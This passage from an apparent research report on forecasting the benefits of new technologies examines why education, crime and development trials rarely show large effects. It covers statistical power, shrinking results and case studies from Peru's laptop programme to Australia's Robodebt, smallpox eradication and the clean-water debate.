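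Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* also expresses this figure as a 51.7% chance that a randomly chosen treated pupil will score higher than a randomly chosen untreated one. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis note that a whole year of growing up and going to school raises reading scores by only about 0.23 SD at the end of primary school. A gain of 0.06 SD is therefore about a quarter of a year's progress, which would be a good return from a cheap programme but a poor one from an expensive programme.

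The Stainless Steel Law has held up better. A well-known synthesis of more than 800 reviews of education research put the typical effect at 0.40 SD, over six times the mean of 0.06 SD in these trials. Random assignment explains part of the gap. In one comparison, randomised studies averaged 0.16 SD and other studies 0.23 SD. Journals also prefer favourable results, and researchers who write their own tests tend to find bigger gains. Sims and colleagues report a median effect of 0.17 SD on narrow tests that closely match what a programme teaches and 0.10 SD on broad ones. If a company reports that its AI tutor raised scores by 0.4 SD, a forecaster should find out who wrote the test before comparing that figure with 0.06 SD.

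### Why the share of positive trials is not the share that work

A trial can easily miss a real benefit, so counts like these do not support Good Science Project's conclusion that 80 to 90% or more of education programmes will not work. A trial's power is its chance of producing a significant result when the programme has an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Of the 141 school trials, only nine had that much power to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. The average trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.21 SD or more.

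Trials also make the opposite mistake. By the usual convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that far from zero no more than 5% of the time. Half of those flukes point upward, so about 2.5% of useless programmes will appear to help. Putting the two errors together gives

share positive = (share that work × power) + (share that do not work × 2.5%),

and rearranging gives

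share that work = (share positive − 2.5%) ÷ (power − 2.5%).

Take the lowest of the school rates, 9%. If the trials had 50% power, the share of programmes that work would be

(9 − 2.5) ÷ (50 − 2.5) ≈ 14%,

and with 30% power it would be

(9 − 2.5) ÷ (30 − 2.5) ≈ 24%.

Suppose 14 of 100 programmes work. Trials with 50% power would detect seven of them, and about two of the other 86 would look successful by chance, giving nine apparent successes. So the true success rate could be well above the published one, even though about two of the nine published successes are flukes.

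| Share of trials that are positive | 80% power | 50% power | 30% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8% | 14% | 24% |
| 12% | 12% | 20% | 35% |
| 23% | 26% | 43% | 75% |

The 80% column may suit the 9% figure best, because that figure comes from 77 programmes whose trials the reviewers had already screened for size, among other things. The estimate would then be about 8%. But the reviewers asked only whether each trial was large enough to detect a "meaningful" effect, and a trial with 80% power to detect a gain of 0.2 SD may have very little power to detect a gain of 0.06 SD. So perhaps 8% of the programmes had a large effect, but the count is very weak evidence of how many had a small one.

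The share of trials with significantly positive results is not enough to tell whether a few programmes help a lot or most help a little. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated that their trials had, on average, 23% power to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. If all 141 programmes had raised scores by exactly that much, about 23% of the trials should have come out significantly positive, and 23% did. This is an extreme case, and the real effects must have differed between programmes, because the results varied more than chance would allow and four were significantly negative.

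Stevenson tries to deal with this problem in a footnote on the crime trials. Suppose, she writes, that they had only 40% power to detect an effect large enough to matter. Then at least 40% should have been positive if such an effect existed, whereas only 24% were. This is a good argument against the idea that all the programmes worked. It does not show that few of them did, because the formula above turns her own numbers into

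(24 − 2.5) ÷ (40 − 2.5) ≈ 57%.

That figure is probably too high. Researchers often leave failed trials unpublished, so the 24% is inflated, and the formula assumes that every programme has either the same benefit or none. But a forecaster who assumes 40% power cannot also treat 24% as the success rate.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis compared how well each trial's results fitted two hypotheses, one of no effect and one of a plausible benefit. They called a trial uninformative if neither hypothesis made its results at least three times as likely as the other did. By that test, 23% of the trials supported a benefit, 38% supported no effect, and 40% were uninformative. This is more informative than a simple count of successes and failures, because many of the trials counted as failures were uninformative.

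### Why promising results shrink

Low power also makes successful trials overstate the benefit. The typical trial in the English and American collection had a margin of error of about 0.12 SD either way. Suppose a programme raises scores by 0.06 SD. An estimate from such a trial has to be above 0.12 SD to be significant, so every trial that detects the benefit will show at least twice the true effect. The significant estimates will average about 0.15 SD. Trials that correctly estimate the effect at 0.06 SD will be counted as null results.

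Funders and journalists introduce a bias when they pick out the significant results, because they leave out the low estimates that balance the high ones. *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022) estimates the size of this bias for 22 programmes that the Education Endowment Foundation had labelled promising. The researchers took a likely true effect for each programme from other studies, simulated many repeats of the original trial, and kept only the repeats that would have counted as a success. On average, these repeats exaggerated the effect by 52% or more. At that rate, a promising result of 0.15 SD would correspond to a true effect of about 0.10 SD.

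When a larger trial later finds a smaller benefit, people usually blame the way others delivered the programme, and sometimes they are right. Rossi describes an experiment in Baltimore in which three months of small payments to released prisoners cut re-arrests by 8%. When state employment agencies in Texas and Georgia took over the payments, they made them conditional on being unemployed. Recipients stayed out of work longer, and the reduction in re-arrests disappeared. But the estimate will shrink somewhat even if the second team does everything as the first did, because the first estimate was partly luck.

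In the i3 fund, programmes with earlier evidence behind them were more likely to show a benefit. Only 15% of the grants for new ideas led to a significant benefit, compared with 48% of those for expanding ideas with some evidence and 56% of those for taking well-supported ideas to a national scale. Part of that gap may come from statistical power, since the bigger grants paid for work in more schools. Barbara Goodson, the report's lead author, told The Hechinger Report that the department had learned over time to require larger samples, even for early ideas (*Only a quarter of federally funded education innovations benefited students, report says*). The rest of the gap is presumably real, and it is large enough that a forecaster should give a tested programme a higher starting probability than an untested one.

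### Whether society pushes back

Stevenson thinks the poor record reflects how society works. She compares a person in a social programme to an orange pushed up the side of a bowl, which rolls back down once the pushing stops. She calls the forces that return people to their earlier path "stabilizers". A training scheme may give someone a temporary job and some skills, but whatever made it hard for them to find work will still be there when the scheme ends. Reformers hope for what she calls a cascade, in which a small change leads to large and lasting ones. She argues that cascades are rare, and that a programme's effects depend so much on local circumstances that one that works in one city often fails in the next.

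Much of her evidence comes from attempts to repeat celebrated successes. In Minneapolis, researchers randomly decided whether police officers responding to a domestic violence call would arrest the suspect or only give advice and separate the couple. Arrest substantially reduced repeat incidents over the next six months, and Rossi listed the experiment among the exceptions to his Iron Law. The government then paid for six more trials, but only one showed a significant benefit. In Hawaii, a probation programme called HOPE punished every violation immediately with a short jail stay, and greatly reduced both drug use and time spent incarcerated. At least 160 places adopted similar programmes, but researchers found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation in trials at five sites.

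These disappointments fit Stevenson's theory, but they would also occur if the first results had been exaggerated. Both experiments attracted imitators because their results were so striking. Gains that appear and then fade within a single study are better evidence for stabilisers. Job Corps raised the earnings of disadvantaged young people for several years before the gains disappeared. But even fading can be hard to establish. The Hechinger Report describes a tutoring scheme called Reading Recovery, whose pupils made large gains in first grade but had fallen behind similar children by fourth grade, when three-quarters of the children had dropped out of the study.

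Stevenson accepts that some benefits last. Children whose families moved out of very poor neighbourhoods before they turned 13 later earned more and attended college more often. Summer jobs have repeatedly kept teenagers out of trouble with the law, though they haven't raised their later wages. She also limits her claim to narrow programmes that researchers can test by lottery, and to effects that are indirect or meant to last. Few researchers test immediate effects, such as whether a subsidised job gives someone work while the subsidy continues. Similarly, the trials she reviews give little reason to doubt that a translation app will help a patient talk to a doctor today, but some reason to doubt that it will make the patient healthier next year.

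Vital City, a New York policy magazine, published several responses to this record. *The Case for Optimism* blames poor delivery, such as badly trained staff with too many cases, and criticises Stevenson for relying almost entirely on a 2006 survey. The second criticism is only partly fair, since the HOPE trials and several of her other examples are more recent. The essay lists dozens of newer trials that found benefits but does not give the number that found none, so we cannot calculate a success rate from it. It does offer one good counterexample to her claim that cheap measures rarely have large effects: text messages that remind people of their court dates.

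Liebman doubts that better delivery would be enough, because even well-run and much-praised programmes have failed to show a benefit. One of these, in Camden, New Jersey, gave intensive support to the heaviest users of health care. He concludes that nearly every trial should include a third group of people who receive the programme's cost in cash. A programme that is better than nothing may still help people less than the money would. The same comparison would be a fair test of an AI service for poor households.

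Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists* challenges Stevenson most directly, accepting her account of the record but not her explanation. Most new ideas fail in every field, including medicine, and the 2013 education count cites reports that 80 to 90% of some 13,000 experiments at Google and Microsoft found no significant effect. Social problems are also very old, so people have had centuries to try the obvious remedies and adopt the ones that worked. Most remedies still to be discovered will bring small improvements, which small trials cannot detect.

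The essay's best example is health insurance. Earlier studies, including randomised trials, generally found that insurance did not reduce deaths. Two later studies, one of more than four million people and the other of nearly nine million, found that it did. The effect was small in percentage terms but amounted to thousands of lives saved a year nationwide.

The two explanations suggest different forecasts for a new technology. If stabilisers cause most of the disappointments, they will hinder a new technology as much as a new training course. If programmes disappoint because they recycle old ideas, a technology that can do something new has a better chance. But new drugs often start from new science and most of them fail, so a technology with a similar record would still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

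## Technologies delivered as programmes

School laptops, cleaner stoves and automated welfare systems are technologies delivered as programmes. They resemble most current AI projects more closely than job training or policing does, and researchers have followed some of them for a decade or longer. Their results include large falls in child deaths, but a court ruled one of them, a debt-collection scheme, unlawful.

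### One Laptop per Child

In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, founding chairman of the MIT Media Lab, set out to give children in the developing world a $100 laptop. InternetNews' *Negroponte's $100 Notebook* quotes him as telling a conference in Boston that "the motivation is to eliminate poverty". In a lecture to the Carnegie Council he called the programme "really an education project; not a laptop project" and spoke of producing as many as 200 million machines in the second year. He wanted teachers on his side but did not consider them the main agents of change, because he thought children did most of the work themselves. Part of his evidence came from Maine, which had been giving pupils laptops since 2002. He said that truancy there had dropped almost to zero and that pupils were bombarding their teachers with email. Both are signs of enthusiasm, which may or may not lead to learning.

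Governments ended up paying about $200 for each machine, known as an XO. The two largest programmes were Peru's, which bought 902,000, and Uruguay's, which bought 585,000. Together they accounted for less than 1% of the 200 million. In Peru, $200 was roughly two-fifths of what the state spent on a primary pupil in a year.

Peru's government used a lottery to decide which poor rural schools would join its laptop programme, which made a long-term trial possible. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) followed 531 of the 956 schools in the original lottery, 296 with the programme and 235 without. It left out 105 one-teacher schools, because the government gave laptops to all of them, and 320 schools from an earlier evaluation, because that evaluation's control schools later joined the programme. The earlier evaluation had found no gain in achievement or enrolment after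 15 months.

By the end of 2009 almost every pupil in the treatment schools had an XO laptop, loaded with some 200 books and 39 applications but without internet access. Results did not improve after the 15-month evaluation, which supporters could reasonably have called too early because teachers need time to learn how to use computers well. The researchers pooled second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016 and ruled out gains larger than 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading, both below the average gain of 0.06 SD in the English and American school trials. Second-graders had used the laptops for only two years, but the pupils they tracked to eighth grade also did no better than the control group.

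Pupils got better at using XO laptops, by 0.40 standard deviations. They improved much less at using ordinary computers and not at all at using the internet, and tests of reasoning, vocabulary and memory showed no clear gain. Teachers in the treatment schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, yet their computer skills were no better. They reported using computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in control schools, who reported 3.7 hours.

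From 2011 the government gave the control schools some laptops too, and by 2019 they had 0.4 per pupil. This could have hidden a benefit in the later years, but it probably didn't, because the findings also held for the earlier years, when the gap in laptops was wider.

The *Journal of Public Economics* version of *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) reported no significant effect on academic performance, primary or secondary school completion, or university enrolment. The university result is the weakest of these because only about 6% of the pupils went on to higher education.

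### Why a reported harm disappeared

The Inter-American Development Bank's summary of the working paper *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024) reported "negative and significant effects" on finishing primary and secondary school on time, but the 2025 abstract does not mention any harm to school completion.

The estimate itself hardly moved. In 2024 the fall in on-time primary completion was 2.2 percentage points, and in a brief on the published paper, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, put it at 2.1. The difference lies mainly in how much weight the researchers gave to one result among many. If a useless programme has 20 unrelated outcomes and researchers test each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is

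1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The working paper already included a correction for this problem. After the correction, on-time completion had a q-value of 0.134, so anyone who accepts results of that strength should expect about 13% of them to be false alarms. Most researchers set the limit at 5% or 10%. The body of the paper therefore advised caution, but the abstract did not. In a later summary, VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), the researchers combined their separate outcomes into two measures, one for test performance and one for years of schooling. Neither showed a significant effect. The 2026 brief describes the estimates for on-time completion as too imprecise to rule out no effect.

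Even in 2024, the reported harm was only a delay in finishing primary school, and pupils in the laptop schools were as likely as others to finish eventually. The published abstract still reports that the share of pupils moving up a grade each year was about one percentage point lower in the laptop schools, but after correction that result is barely significant at the 10% level. A forecaster should therefore record this case as no academic benefit, with a possible small harm, and should be wary of anyone who cites the 2024 abstract as proof that laptops keep children from finishing school.

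### Software that adapts to the pupil

Other trials of computers in schools have found gains, losses and no effect. *Upgrading Education with Technology*, a review of experimental research by Escueta, Nickow and colleagues (2020), separates programmes that hand out devices from those that use software to teach something specific, which makes the results look less contradictory. Giving pupils computers generally increased their computer use and skills but did not improve their schoolwork. But 20 of the 30 studies of software that helps pupils practise a subject found a significant benefit, most often in mathematics. That share is far higher than the 23% in the English and American school trials, although it is probably inflated because journals are more likely to publish positive results.

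A narrower review, Major, Francis and Tsapali (2021), pooled 16 randomised trials of personalised learning technology in low- and middle-income countries, with about 53,000 pupils. The average gain was 0.18 SD, but it was 0.35 SD where the software adjusted to each pupil's level. Nobody randomly assigned the trials to adaptive or non-adaptive software, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the places that chose each kind.

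The best-known example is Mindspark, which an Indian company developed long before today's chatbots. The company promised that its software could find out what each child did not understand and teach from there. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, tested Mindspark in Delhi by recruiting 619 pupils from state middle schools and holding a lottery for free places at after-school Mindspark centres. The idea was plausible there because the average sixth-grader in the trial was about two and a half grades behind in mathematics and could have learned little from a sixth-grade textbook. The centres offered 90 minutes a day, six days a week, half with the software and half in a small group with a teaching assistant.

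After four and a half months, lottery winners were 0.37 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi. They had attended only 58% of the sessions on average. If the gain rises in proportion to attendance, a pupil who came every day would have gained about

0.37 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.64 SD in mathematics.

The weakest pupils gained most relative to similar pupils in the control group, whose progress was close to nil.

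Winners also got extra teaching time and an assistant, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the software. The researchers cite an after-school tutoring scheme in Delhi, though, that gave similar pupils plenty of extra lessons without such software and produced no gain. A second doubt concerns the tests, which the researchers designed to cover a wide range of levels. On the schools' own exams the winners did better in Hindi but not detectably better in mathematics, perhaps because a child who has moved from second-grade to third-grade arithmetic still can't do the sixth-grade paper. A parent who looked only at school marks might therefore have missed the gain in mathematics, which was the larger of the two.

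Muralidharan and Singh later tested a version of the program during the ordinary school day in government schools in Rajasthan. After about 18 months, the gains were roughly 0.2 SD in both subjects. These gains were smaller than in Delhi, as one would expect when a striking result is repeated, but still more than three times the average in the English and American trials. No one has yet followed these pupils for ten years, as researchers did in Peru, so it is still unknown whether the gains last.

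### Cookstoves

Smoke from cooking fires is one of the world's larger causes of early death and killed an estimated 3.1 million people in 2021. In September 2010 Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, launched a Global Alliance for Clean Cookstoves. According to Grainger College of Engineering's *Researcher notes connection between cookstoves and global warming* (2010), she said that stoves costing as little as $25 could save and improve millions of lives and be "as transformative as bed nets". The alliance's target, a proxy outcome, was for 100 million homes to adopt clean stoves and fuels by 2020.

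By then, a trial in the Indian state of Orissa had been testing a cheaper stove. *Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) followed 2,600 households for four years. A respected local charity built them mud stoves with a chimney and an enclosed flame, for about $12.50 each. A public lottery in each village decided which households got a stove at once, which waited about two years and which waited until the end of the study. In laboratory tests, the stove reduced smoke and fuel use. The charity also trained households and helped with repairs, so the researchers considered the programme better than most.

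At first, compared with control households, treated households cooked about 3.5 more meals a week on an improved stove in good condition, or a quarter of their meals. By the third year the difference had halved, because families kept using their old stoves and did not maintain the new ones. The main cooks had 7.5% less carbon monoxide in their breath in the first year, but this effect was gone by the second. Hanna and colleagues found no improvement in lung function, coughs, birth weight or infant deaths. The stoves saved no wood, and households spent more time on repairs. The researchers note that if they had ended the study after a year, they would have projected the early benefit several years forward.

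These stoves were cheap, so a supporter could argue that better technology would have solved the problem. The Household Air Pollution Intervention Network (HAPIN) trial tested that argument in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda. It gave half of 3,200 households a gas stove and free, continuous fuel for about 18 months, and field workers followed up whenever a family went back to wood, which was rare. *Liquefied Petroleum Gas or Biomass for Cooking and Effects on Blood Pressure* (Peel, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that sensors in a subset of these homes detected a wood fire on a median of 0.4% of days. Women's typical exposure to fine particles was 27.8 micrograms per cubic metre of air, 59% lower than the 68.1 in the control group.

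Their health was nevertheless much the same. Average systolic blood pressure was 0.56 mmHg lower with gas (range 2.19 lower to 1.07 higher). *Exposure–response relationships for personal exposure to fine particulate matter* reports that babies were 19.5 grams heavier (range 10 grams lighter to 49 grams heavier). The trial also found no reduction in severe pneumonia or stunting among infants. *Long-term effects of cooking with liquefied petroleum gas or biomass* (Nicolaou, Reuland and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference in height among 683 of the children in Peru who were measured again at ages two to four.

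Some of these null results are more informative than others. The blood pressure and birth weight ranges exclude large benefits. But *Effects of a liquefied petroleum gas stove intervention on stillbirth, congenital anomalies* reported a relative risk of stillbirth of 0.99, with a range from 0.60 to 1.66, so gas might have reduced stillbirths by 40% or increased them by 66%. The benefits may also take longer to appear, or require cleaner air than a single gas stove can provide. Children in a similar trial in Ghana had healthier small airways at age four, and a sturdier wood stove in Guatemala seemed to reduce severe pneumonia, though not pneumonia overall.

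The stoves in Orissa failed largely because people didn't use them. Households in HAPIN used theirs almost perfectly, which suggests that the expected health gains were too high. Those expectations came mostly from comparing homes that already burned different fuels. For example, in surveys of more than 550,000 children in 59 countries, those in homes that burned solid fuel had 58% higher odds of stunting, even after adjustment for other factors. But such homes are usually poorer in many ways, and researchers can't adjust for all of these differences with survey data.

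### Bed nets and chlorine

Clinton's comparison with bed nets set a high standard. African heads of state, meeting in Abuja in 2000, had promised to halve malaria deaths on the continent by 2010, partly by getting insecticide-treated nets to people at risk. They already had good evidence. In the Cochrane review *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018) pooled five trials with more than 200,000 participants and found that treated nets reduced child deaths from all causes by 17% compared with no nets. That amounts to 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected, or one life for about

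1,000 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 179 children sleeping under nets for a year.

The measure includes deaths from every cause, so it does not depend on anyone correctly diagnosing malaria in a remote village.

The trials may have made nets look somewhat better than they were in everyday use. Hanna and colleagues point out that in several of the main trials, staff returned every six months to re-treat the nets, and presumably reminded families to use them. In one trial, households signed forms accepting that the nets still belonged to the project. Manufacturers later solved much of this problem with nets that keep their insecticide for years. Mosquitoes then evolved resistance to the usual insecticide, which is a reason to discount the old figure today. However, nets with a second active ingredient have done well in recent trials.

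Some researchers also feared that nets would only postpone deaths, because protected children would build up less immunity. About two decades after a study of some 6,700 young children in Tanzania, Fink and colleagues (2022) traced most of the participants. Those who had been sleeping under treated nets at the time of at least half of the early visits had a 43% lower risk of dying than those who had used them less. Families who used nets regularly may have been more careful in other ways, so the true effect is probably smaller, but the result does not support the fear.

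Africa still missed the Abuja target. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that the continent's malaria death rate fell by about a third during the decade. Anyone scoring the promise as either kept or broken would call it broken, even though nets were by then preventing tens of millions of cases a year.

Chlorine is older and even cheaper. Its promoters mostly promised that it would reduce diarrhoea, and researchers disagreed for years about whether it did. Many trials relied on mothers' reports, and reviewers saw no clear benefit in the few where families could not tell whether their water contained chlorine. Pickering and colleagues (2019) then ran a trial in Dhaka, Bangladesh, that kept families from knowing which treatment they received. They fitted shared water points with devices that automatically added either chlorine or, in the control group, vitamin C, so families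 did not have to do anything. Children who drank the chlorinated water had 23% less diarrhoea than those in the control group.

Very few water trials had enough children to measure an effect on deaths. If 20 of 1,000 children died in the control group and 15 of 1,000 in the chlorine group, chance could easily explain the difference, so the trial would count as a null result even if chlorine had prevented a quarter of the deaths. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Kremer et al., 2023) pooled death counts from more than a dozen trials, most of which were designed to study something else. It found that water treatment, usually with chlorine, reduced the odds of a young child's death by roughly a quarter. The range of uncertainty is wide, and the estimate depends on old data from researchers who were willing to retrieve it. Even half that effect would make chlorine one of the cheapest known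 ways to save a life.

Whether people use a technology matters here too. In rural Kenya, few households bought chlorine from shops to treat their water at home. When researchers installed free dispensers beside the springs where people collected water, more than half of households used them. The record of chlorine therefore covers two programmes that used the same chemical but had very different results.

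### Grid connections in Kenya

Kenya also provides a warning about more ambitious infrastructure. In 2015 its government began a national programme to connect rural homes to the electricity grid, with the aim of universal access by 2020. Officials had been discussing such a programme with very little evidence on what people wanted or would gain, according to a policy brief from IGC (2017), a research centre that advises governments. For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) worked with the country's rural electrification agency to offer connections at randomly chosen prices. The trial covered 2,289 households without electricity in 150 communities, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Subsidies on the Demand for Electrification in Rural Kenya*.

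Almost every household accepted a free connection. At $171, the price the government later adopted, only about a quarter did, and hardly anyone paid the full price of $398. Connected households used very little power, and the researchers found no meaningful gains in income, health or education in the medium term. In an earlier paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Demand for and Costs of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram estimated that connections were worth far less to households than they cost to build, whatever the price charged. Willingness to pay may understate the benefit when people are poor and cannot borrow, but that less easily explains why households used so little power even when the connection was free.

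Critics such as Auth, in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, object that the gains take decades, as they did in the rural United States after the 1930s. The Kenyan trial cannot refute this, because its households had been connected for less than three years. But in Rwanda, Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, studied 41 communities up to a decade after the grid arrived. Nearly half of the households were still unconnected, and consumption remained low and had not grown. Large benefits may still come, but electricity use would have to rise first.

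### Electronic health records

In 2005 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an influential forecast of the benefits of electronic medical records. Hillestad and colleagues estimated that the records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year, about 4% of what it then spent on health care, by making care safer and more efficient. They assumed that nearly all providers would adopt connected systems and use them effectively. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office objected that they had estimated potential savings rather than likely ones. Companies that sold such systems, including General Electric and Cerner, had helped pay for the study.

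In 2009 Congress set aside tens of billions of dollars to encourage doctors and hospitals to switch to electronic health records. The share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. In 2013 two RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones, reassessed the savings forecast for these records and found that the savings had not appeared. Annual health spending had instead risen from about $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Kellermann and Jones blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange records, and providers who had not reorganised their work, but they thought the original savings were still achievable.

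Spending might have risen even more without the records, so the rise does not show that they failed. Agha (2014) made a better comparison, using 2.5 million Medicare admissions at 3,900 hospitals that adopted information technology at different times. After adoption, bills rose by about 1.3%, with no sign of savings even five years later, and patients' death rates barely changed. Miller and Tucker (2011), however, found that electronic records substantially reduced deaths among newborns. Both studies cover the years before the big federal push, and as natural experiments they are less reliable than randomised trials. Together, they make it plausible that electronic records benefit some patients but unlikely that they save 4%.

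### Robodebt

From 2016 to 2020, Australia's government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, the government aimed to save A$4.77 billion through recovered debts and lower administrative costs.

The system compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records, and often spread the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Even if they had correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, the system would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging suited people with steady salaries, which people on benefits are the least likely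 to have.

Claimants had to prove the debt wrong, often with old payslips, and the system treated a failure to reply as agreement. The letters did not explain the calculation or give a number to call. Compliance officers had warned of problems in early 2016, and in December the main council of welfare charities asked the government to suspend the scheme. Managers continued to judge it by gross savings, which included false debts as well as real ones.

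After a federal court ruled the scheme unlawful, the government agreed to a A$1.8 billion settlement, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero. At least two suicides were associated with the scheme. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) recounts that the judge who approved the settlement called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the history of Australian social security. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

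The harm this fix did is clear even without a control group. The case also shows that a programme can do worse than the null results found in many schools. People can leave a laptop unused, which wastes only the money spent on it, but they cannot ignore a government decision about their income.

### The cases side by side

These programmes were chosen because they are well documented and their results differ, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Readers can use the table to find the case most like a newly promised technology, and to see which outcome to ask about and how long to wait for it.

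| Programme | Promise | Outcome measured | Effect | Time to evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Laptop per Child, Peru | Better education, less poverty | Test scores and schooling | No significant gain; better XO skills | 15 months, then 10 years |
| Mindspark, Delhi | Teaching at each pupil's level | Mathematics and Hindi scores | +0.37 and +0.23 SD | 4.5 months |
| Mud stoves, India | Less smoke, better health | Smoke exposure and health | Small fall in smoke for one year; no health gain | 4 years |
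| Gas stoves and free fuel, four countries | Better health from cleaner air | Birth weight, pneumonia, growth, blood pressure | Much cleaner air; no significant gain on these outcomes | 18 months; up to 4 years for height |
| Treated bed nets | Half as many malaria deaths in Africa by 2010 | Child deaths from all causes | 17% fewer | Mostly 1–2 years; about 20 in Tanzania |
| Water chlorination | Less illness from unsafe water | Diarrhoea and child deaths | 23% less diarrhoea in Dhaka; odds of death about a quarter lower in pooled trials | Mostly up to 2 years |
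| Grid connections, Kenya | Electricity for every home by 2020 | Income, health and education | No meaningful gain | Under 3 years |
| Electronic health records, US | Savings of over $81 billion a year | Hospital bills and deaths | No savings found; mixed results on deaths | Up to 5 years |
| Robodebt, Australia | A$4.77 billion saved | Lawfulness and accuracy of debts | Unlawful; A$1.8 billion settlement | About 4 years |

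## Technologies that spread across whole societies

The largest benefits on record came from technologies that reached nearly everyone, such as vaccines, clean water and better seeds. Nobody assigned these technologies at random across the world, so researchers have to estimate their effects from chance differences in timing and from historical records. The estimates can differ by a factor of two or more, even for technologies that clearly did a great deal of good.

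### Smallpox vaccination

In 1801, five years after he first tested his smallpox vaccine, Edward Jenner predicted that it would lead to the "annihilation" of the disease. It did so 176 years later, after smallpox had killed around 300 million people in the 20th century alone.

To test vaccination, Jenner gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox, a mild related disease, and some weeks later tried and failed to infect him with smallpox. National death records later showed the same protection on a larger scale. In Sweden, smallpox killed roughly 2,000 people per million each year in the late 18th century, and about a tenth as many in the decades after the government made vaccination compulsory in 1816.

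Better living conditions could explain some of that fall, but they don't explain its last phase as easily. When the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. Ten years later it had disappeared even from Ethiopia and Somalia, which were very poor and at war with each other.

By 1967 the smallpox vaccine had existed for 171 years. The eradication campaign added freeze-dried doses that stayed effective in the heat, a cheap forked needle that volunteers could quickly learn to use, and teams who traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it.

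Later vaccines spread much faster. Fewer than 5% of the world's infants received the basic childhood vaccines in 1974, but about three-quarters did by 1990. Shattock and colleagues (2024) estimated that vaccination against 14 diseases had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974 and accounted for 40% of the fall in infant mortality. These estimates rely on models of how many people would otherwise have caught each disease, so they are less certain than the disappearance of smallpox.

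### Clean water in American cities

Allen Hazen, an American water engineer, estimated in 1904 that for every typhoid death a city prevented by cleaning its water, it would prevent two or three deaths from other causes. A century later, the economists Cutler and Miller (2005) concluded in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* that the benefit had been even larger. They studied 13 large cities that began to filter or chlorinate their water in different years between 1900 and 1936. They treated the differences in timing as a natural experiment and credited the new systems with nearly half of the fall in the cities' death rates and three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality, at a cost of about $500 per year of life saved.

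These estimates have since shrunk. The first correction was to the arithmetic. Cutler and Miller had found that clean water lowered the natural logarithm of the infant death rate by 0.46, and they treated this as a fall of 46%. The correct figure is

1 − e^(−0.46) ≈ 37%.

Infant mortality fell by 62% over the period, so clean water accounted for 37 ÷ 62, or about 59%, of the fall, instead of 74%. Cutler and Miller's *Erratum* also reduced its share of the fall in deaths at all ages, but only from 43% to 41%.

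The second correction weakened the finding more. Anderson, Charles and Rees checked the original records and found that 79 of the 410 infant death counts in the data were wrong. Fixing them cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by two-thirds. The effect on total deaths halved when they calculated every death rate from the Census Bureau's population figures. Their own study of 25 cities from 1900 to 1940, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (2022), found that filtration reduced infant mortality by 11–12%. If that figure also holds for Cutler and Miller's cities, filtration explains less than a fifth of the 62% fall.

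Cutler and Miller (2022), in a comment also titled *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, accepted the clear data mistakes and a smaller effect on infants, but still credited filtration with 38% of the fall in total deaths. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which population figures to use and how to treat years when a city had clean water only part of the time. Neither question has an obviously right answer, because good population data for those years are hard to find.

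Hazen's rule offers a rough check. In Cutler and Miller's cities, typhoid accounted for about 8% of the fall in total deaths. If clean water caused nearly all of that and, under the rule, prevented two or three other deaths for each typhoid death, it explains between 23% and 31% of the total fall. That is below 38%, but still a large benefit from pipes and filters. The rule came from a handful of cities, so it can't settle the argument.

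Chlorine worked well in the Dhaka trial, so it is puzzling that Anderson and colleagues found no overall effect on infant mortality. *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, an NBER summary of their research, reports that chlorine reduced deaths among Black infants by 9% but had no detectable effect among white infants. They suggest that white families may already have been able to boil or disinfect their water. They also caution that they cannot judge the great sewer systems of the 19th century, because their data begin in 1900, when urban death rates had been falling for decades.

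### High-yield crops

In March 1968 William Gaud, who ran the American government's foreign aid agency, told an audience that new farming methods had the makings of a revolution. According to Wikipedia's *Green Revolution*, he called it the Green Revolution to contrast it with the violent red revolution of the Soviets. American officials helped pay for plant breeding partly because they feared that hungry peasants in Asia and Latin America would turn to communism.

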